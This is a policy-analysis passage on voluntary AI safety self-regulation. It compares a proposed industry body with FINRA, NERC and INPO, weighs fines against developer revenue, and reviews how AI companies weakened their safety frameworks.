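Anthropic's revenue gives a rough upper bound on the gain from avoiding a 30-day delay. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in November. That is about $185 million a day, or $5.5 billion over 30 days.

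Delaying one model for 30 days would probably cost much less than this bound. Anthropic would keep selling its existing models, some customers would wait, and the company would save the cost of running the new model in the meantime. But the bound covers only those 30 days, and the losses could continue for years if a rival launched first and kept the customers it won.

The table compares four penalties with that revenue. FINRA's largest fine as of the end of 2025 was the $57 million it imposed on Robinhood in 2021 for failures that included outages and misleading information.

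| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic would take to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's largest fine | $57 million | 7.4 hours |
| FINRA's largest fine of 2025 | $26 million | 3.4 hours |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |

Even if punishment were certain, the first RAISE fine would deter a company only if the delay cost it less than $1 million, or about 0.02% of the upper bound. FINRA's largest fine would deter it only if the delay cost less than about 1% of the bound. If the delay cost 5% of the bound, or $277 million, and the company had an even chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $554 million, almost ten times FINRA's largest fine.

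The comparison is somewhat unfair to New York, because the legislature wrote the RAISE Act mainly to make developers disclose their practices and incidents, not to stop a launch. A company that broke the law would also face consequences beyond the fine, including lawsuits, lost contracts and the resignation of staff who joined because they cared about safety. Many executives would obey for reasons other than money, but an enforcement system is needed for those who would not otherwise obey.

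One solution is to scale the fine with the company's revenue. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If the company had an even chance of being fined that amount, the expected cost would be about $1 billion, compared with the $277 million in the example.

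The other solution is to let the regulator keep a model off the market until it passes, so that a developer cannot profit from launching early and paying a fine later. The regulator then does not have to estimate what a launch is worth. Expulsion works the same way against a brokerage firm.

### A failed test a week before launch

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on the 15th of the month. On the 8th, outside testers find that the model can break into hospital networks despite its safeguards. The developer thinks the test is unrealistic and has already booked the launch event.

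A FINRA-style law for AI with the powers Thomas proposes would forbid releasing a model that had not passed testing. The developer could strengthen the safeguards and ask for another test, or dispute the result. Either way, it would probably miss its launch date of the 15th. If the developer released the model anyway, the supervising agency could order it off the market and impose a large fine.

Such a law would reverse FINRA's usual practice, which is to suspend a fine until the appeal is decided. The developer would have to delay its launch during the appeal, even if the test was faulty. The law should therefore give the supervising agency only a few days to review a failed test that the developer disputes.

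In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, a developer whose model failed the tests could still launch it. The standards body would have no power to stop the launch, although federal agencies involved in the tests might know about the failure. The administration could then use its existing powers, as it did with export controls in June. This would bring back the improvised intervention that the companies had wanted a standards body to replace. Kahn reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sees the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones.

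A failed test could delay the move to compulsory testing. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had proved effective, but a developer whose model had just failed would have a strong incentive to argue that they were not effective. If the tests remained voluntary until the companies were satisfied with them, the compulsory phase might never begin. Setting a fixed date, or letting the supervising agency alone decide, would prevent this.

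Once the tests were compulsory, the developer could not release the model in the United States. But the developer might still launch it abroad on the 15th, and a criminal there could use it against an American hospital. Hassabis does not explain how a developer could appeal, so Congress would have to add a procedure.

Under SAFA as reported, the developer and its testers might be the only ones who ever learn of the failure. If SAFA did find out, it could ask the developer to delay the launch. The other two founders might support the request out of concern for hospitals or because the delay would benefit them, and the developer could accuse them of self-interest either way. The developer could then launch on time and remain a member, unless the founders had already agreed on a penalty.

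California could still act if the developer's published framework had promised not to release a model that failed. But the attorney general would first have to find out about the test, and the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation. SAFA's founders could improve on this before it opens by requiring testers to send every failed result to SAFA and CAISI the same day, and by letting SAFA's staff announce any launch that went ahead after a failure. These changes wouldn't prevent the developer from releasing its model on the 15th, but they would let the hospitals know what it could do.

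## How voluntary schemes in other industries became binding

SAFA's weak powers would matter less if it were likely to gain stronger ones soon. Hassabis expects his own standards body to gain them, writing that formalisation "could quickly follow" once its tests have proved effective and robust. Brokers, power companies and nuclear operators in the United States have all regulated themselves voluntarily, and two of the three schemes later became binding.

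| Body | Voluntary from | What prompted a law | Statute | Bound the whole industry from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's predecessor (brokers) | 1935 | The Supreme Court ended the New Deal industry codes | 1938 | 1983 |
| NERC (electricity grid) | 1968 | The 2003 blackout | 2005 | 2007 |
| INPO (nuclear plants) | 1979 | No law followed | None | Never |

### The investment bankers

FINRA's history begins with the Investment Bankers' Association of America, which investment houses founded in 1912 to raise standards in their business. The association had no enforcement power, and many members preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*.

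In 1933, Congress let industries draft codes of fair competition that became law once the president approved them. The association drafted one for dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges. The SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation* recounts that about 2,200 dealers approved the code and 44 objected. The code bound all of them, and an industry committee could fine registered dealers or cancel their registration.

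The Supreme Court struck down the law behind the codes in May 1935, in *Schechter Poultry v. United States*. The bankers' committee continued as a voluntary body with the SEC's encouragement, but many dealers left once they were free to. In an October 1938 speech, *A Discussion of the Maloney Act Program*, SEC commissioner George Mathews put the committee's membership at "more than half" of those who had agreed to the code.

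The SEC meant the voluntary body to be temporary. Its commissioners wanted the industry to find out what kind of organisation it needed, and then the SEC would ask Congress to give that organisation legal power. In January 1938, Senator Francis Maloney introduced a bill that the SEC had largely drafted. The industry negotiated changes, such as limiting punishment to dealers who "willfully violated" a rule. It had considerable leverage because the SEC's staff admitted they knew little about how this market worked.

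The Maloney Act became law that June, five months after the bill's introduction. Small firms then worried that the large eastern houses would run the new association, and the SEC insisted that it elect new officers after registering. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year.

This case fits Hassabis's forecast best. The voluntary body gained statutory backing about three years after the Supreme Court's decision, because both the industry and the government thought the experiment had gone well. But the government already had an agency ready to supervise the body and planned to seek a law. The dealers had also spent about 18 months under a binding code, and the voluntary body's leaders wanted to restore much of it.

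The Maloney Act left brokers free to stay out of the association. Mathews emphasised this to the bankers as one of its attractions. Congress did not require brokers to join until 1983, 45 years after the Act.

### The electricity grid

A blackout across the northeastern United States and Ontario in November 1965 showed that one utility's failure could spread through its neighbours' networks. In 1968, on the advice of a federal commission, the industry founded the National Electric Reliability Council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The council wrote voluntary standards for running the grid. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) says that compliance depended entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

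This arrangement came under strain in the 1990s, when governments opened electricity markets to competition. Most utilities had been regional monopolies, so they could spend money on reliability without risking the loss of customers to a company that spent less. Competition removed that protection. A panel convened by NERC and a task force at the Energy Department both concluded that the standards had to become mandatory.

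NERC redesigned itself within about a year, borrowing heavily from the SEC's system of self-regulatory organisations. It also helped write the law that would give it power. Early drafts ran into disputes over how to divide authority between the states and the federal government, which supporters of AI legislation also disagree about. NERC, the Energy Department and the industry merged the best parts of several drafts, and NERC's board approved the result in February 1999. A broad coalition of power companies and large customers supported it. Members of Congress put the text into several bills over the next few years, but none passed.

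On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Estimates of the economic loss range from $4 billion to $10 billion, according to the Canadian government's *After the Blackout*. Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards contributed directly to the blackout. CBS News reported that the Ohio power company and others had "largely ignored" many of the voluntary rules. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said the industry had needed mandatory rules "for probably the last decade", according to The Electricity Forum's *North American Power Officials want a Regulated Fix*.

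Congress still took almost two years to pass the reliability law, which it did in August 2005, using NERC's 1999 language almost word for word. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission certified NERC in July 2006 and approved its first 83 binding standards, which took effect in June 2007. A company that broke one could now be fined up to $1 million a day. NERC's new chief executive, Rick Sergel, said that the voluntary guidelines had worked well "to a point, but they were not enough", as ElectricNet (2007) reported.

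The electric grid had voluntary standards for 39 years. For six and a half years before the law passed, the industry was asking for binding ones and had a bill ready. SAFA's founders may sincerely want a statute too, but NERC's experience suggests that an industry's support may not be enough to get one. Starting early did help, because Congress had a finished text to adopt when the blackout made reform urgent.

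### The nuclear operators

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to inspect one another's plants. INPO has never acquired statutory power. Utilities pay for it, and their chief executives sit on its board. It has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

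INPO has a reputation for toughness, though FINRA's critics would expect a body like it to be timid. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) also cites 1998 MIT research that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, describes a "surprising success" for self-regulation.

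The evidence has limits because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there is no American nuclear industry without INPO to compare against. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught. FirstEnergy, the company at the centre of the 2003 blackout, owned the plant.

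Five conditions help explain why INPO works as well as it does.

INPO had few members to oversee. In 2011 it inspected 104 reactors run by 26 utilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It could visit every site about once every two years, and with so few companies, one that performed badly could not go unnoticed.

An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its own reactors. In the United States, reactor owners also share the financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors could owe over $1.5 billion for another company's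 accident.

INPO puts pressure on utilities' chief executives. It gives each one its findings in person, and other chief executives can ask what the company is doing about them. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one utility executive told Claims Journal (2010). The reports are confidential, which makes plant staff more willing to be frank, but the public can't check them.

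A poor INPO rating can raise a nuclear plant's insurance premiums. Jack Devanney, a blogger who prefers INPO to the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Membership is therefore much less voluntary in practice than in law.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is backed by a strong public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a reactor down. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit the training programmes that its rules require, and it checks that work every year. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the utility's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

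Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure was most effective once a regulator had demonstrated its power. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reached a similar view about making offshore drilling safer. In *Changing Business as Usual*, part of its 2011 report, it concluded that the industry would not reduce risks adequately without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not reduce them as far as possible. It also wanted oil executives to put pressure on one another.

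INPO also needed time to establish its authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Senior executives reviewed the institute and chose to strengthen it rather than weaken it. The founders of SAFA will probably face the same choice the first time it criticises one of them.

INPO's position is less secure in 2026. All the established nuclear utilities belong to it, but several reactor startups have hesitated to join. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some said it was too early to commit because the rules for small reactors were still unsettled, though Oklo, a startup backed by Sam Altman, hoped to join. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, partly because its chair considers the industry's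 own safety culture strong. This could weaken NRC oversight, which helped make the industry's self-policing work.

### Does SAFA resemble INPO?

SAFA would have even fewer members than INPO, but INPO started with every company that operated a nuclear plant. An AI company outside SAFA could cause the accident SAFA was trying to prevent.

The founders are only partly exposed to one another's failures. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI soon had to limit its own launch, so one company's dangerous model can cause trouble for another. But an accident could drive customers from the company responsible to its rivals. AI developers also would not have to help pay for a competitor's disaster, because they have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act.

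The chief executives of three AI companies could put pressure on one another, but each might suspect that safety advice from a direct rival was meant to slow their company down. Utilities had less reason for this suspicion when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, because a utility in Georgia had little to gain from holding back one in Illinois.

In a hypothetical industry with two companies, a safety measure costs a company $2 billion. Each company that adopts it makes an accident less likely, which saves both companies $3 billion in expected losses. The table shows each company's gain or loss compared with neither adopting the measure.

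| Who adopts the measure | If customers stay put | If a lone adopter loses $3 billion of business to its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Each gains $4 billion | Each gains $4 billion |
| Only one | Adopter gains $1 billion; rival gains $3 billion | Adopter loses $2 billion; rival gains $6 billion |
| Neither | No change | No change |

Each company does better by adopting the measure, whatever the other does, if customers don't switch companies. But when customers can switch, each does better by refusing, even though both would be better off if both adopted it. A guaranteed penalty of more than $2 billion for refusing would remove that incentive. Peer pressure might also work, but it would have to matter as much to the company as the fine.

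Another advantage for nuclear plants is that the care that prevents accidents also keeps them running and earning money. Jeff Place, an executive at INPO, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, since customers want models that follow instructions, but a month of testing for biological weapons knowledge mostly delays revenue.

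SAFA lacks the other two conditions. Insurers do not require developers to belong to any safety body. CAISI cannot order a company to withdraw a model. An improvised export-control order is a poor substitute for a nuclear regulator that inspects every plant and licenses every reactor.

INPO is still the better comparison for SAFA as reported. Both are private bodies that an industry created without a statute, under pressure from a frightening incident. FINRA is the better model for the binding regulator that Hassabis eventually wants. The founders' choice of FINRA as a model makes SAFA sound closer to having legal power than it is. A comparison with INPO would draw attention to the lack of a public regulator.

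INPO also complicates the case for an independent board. Its directors run the companies it inspects, yet they want it to be strict, because an accident at one company could hurt the others. A brokerage firm usually loses much less when a rival cheats customers, so FINRA needs public governors more. If SAFA's founders want to keep control of its board, they should first create some of the shared liability that gives INPO's directors a reason to be strict. For example, they could sign a contract requiring each company to help pay for a serious accident caused by another member's model.

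### The AI companies' own record

The AI industry has already spent more than three years on voluntary self-regulation. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. In the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to work on technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to support industry standards. They also invited others to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023).

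The Frontier Model Forum's three official tasks are identifying best practices, advancing research and sharing information. As the Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* describes them, none involves checking whether members follow the practices or punishing those that don't. The Forum can do useful work without those powers, but it resembles the bankers' association of 1912 more than INPO.

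Individual companies made firmer promises from September 2023, when they began to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies that had published frameworks. Nothing had compelled them to, which is a point in favour of starting voluntarily.

The promises proved easy to change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that the frameworks had "weak teeth". A panel of seven experts graded nine companies, and none scored above a C+. The frameworks often lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who could stop a launch. OpenAI's leaders, for example, could overrule its internal safety advisers.

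The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors did. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

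The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the panel relied mainly on what companies had published. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group with a different proposal, reached much the same conclusion. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of having "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments, with no outside standard to stop it.

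The companies have a serious reason for these changes. A company that kept an unconditional promise to pause might lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. When Anthropic revised its policy, it argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI said that before loosening a safeguard it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and still keep its protections stronger than its rival's.

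This problem, shown in the table above, is a good argument against relying on one company's promise. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that binds every competitor, because such a rule would remove the reason for breaking the promise. SAFA could help if its members agreed to keep their commitments together, but a developer outside SAFA would still give them an excuse to loosen their standards.

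Voluntary frameworks have already led to one law, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, 28 months after the first companies began publishing frameworks. This speed supports Hassabis's optimism more than NERC's history does. However, the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. ARI says no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

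### Whether to start without a law

The pragmatic case for starting voluntarily is that the alternative may be to do nothing. The administration had rejected licensing before its draft order for a regulator stalled. A voluntary body could begin testing while Congress debated, and its mistakes would do less damage because companies could still ignore a faulty test. It could also train the experts that a later regulator would need. In the 1930s, the SEC learned about the brokers' market from the voluntary body it later supervised.

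Yoshua Bengio accepts this argument but objects that Hassabis's proposal has no clear route to compulsory rules. Kahn reports that Bengio also wants independent auditors to check whether companies have met the standards, which would make it harder for them to pass off a weak voluntary scheme as a success.

Bengio's objection has considerable historical support. Only the brokers' body began with a plan for a law, which came about three years later. NERC's came after 37 years. INPO did well enough that Congress did not legislate. People might therefore cite an apparently successful voluntary AI body as evidence that no law is needed, the opposite of what Hassabis predicts.

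ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would reverse his sequence. The government would set binding standards and examine developers from the outset. Private evaluators would take on some of the work only after an official certified, against fixed criteria, that enough qualified ones existed. The government would permanently keep a share of the examinations. Each new set of standards would have to protect the public at least as well as the last.

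This plan avoids the risk that a voluntary phase never ends. But it requires Congress to act first and the government to hire experts it does not yet have. If Congress took as long to pass it as it took to pass the electricity bill, developers would spend more than six years under whatever rules they and the states had written. A voluntary body would be worth having during that time, provided it did not delay Congress.

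SAFA's founders could reduce that danger by copying what NERC did in 1999. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, but they disagree about who should hold the authority. They could negotiate a single bill, publish it when SAFA opens and commit to supporting it in Congress. The bill would favour its authors in places, as NERC's probably did, so Congress should be ready to rewrite it. But if a serious AI accident made legislation urgent, lawmakers would have a text to start from and a public record of what the companies had agreed to.
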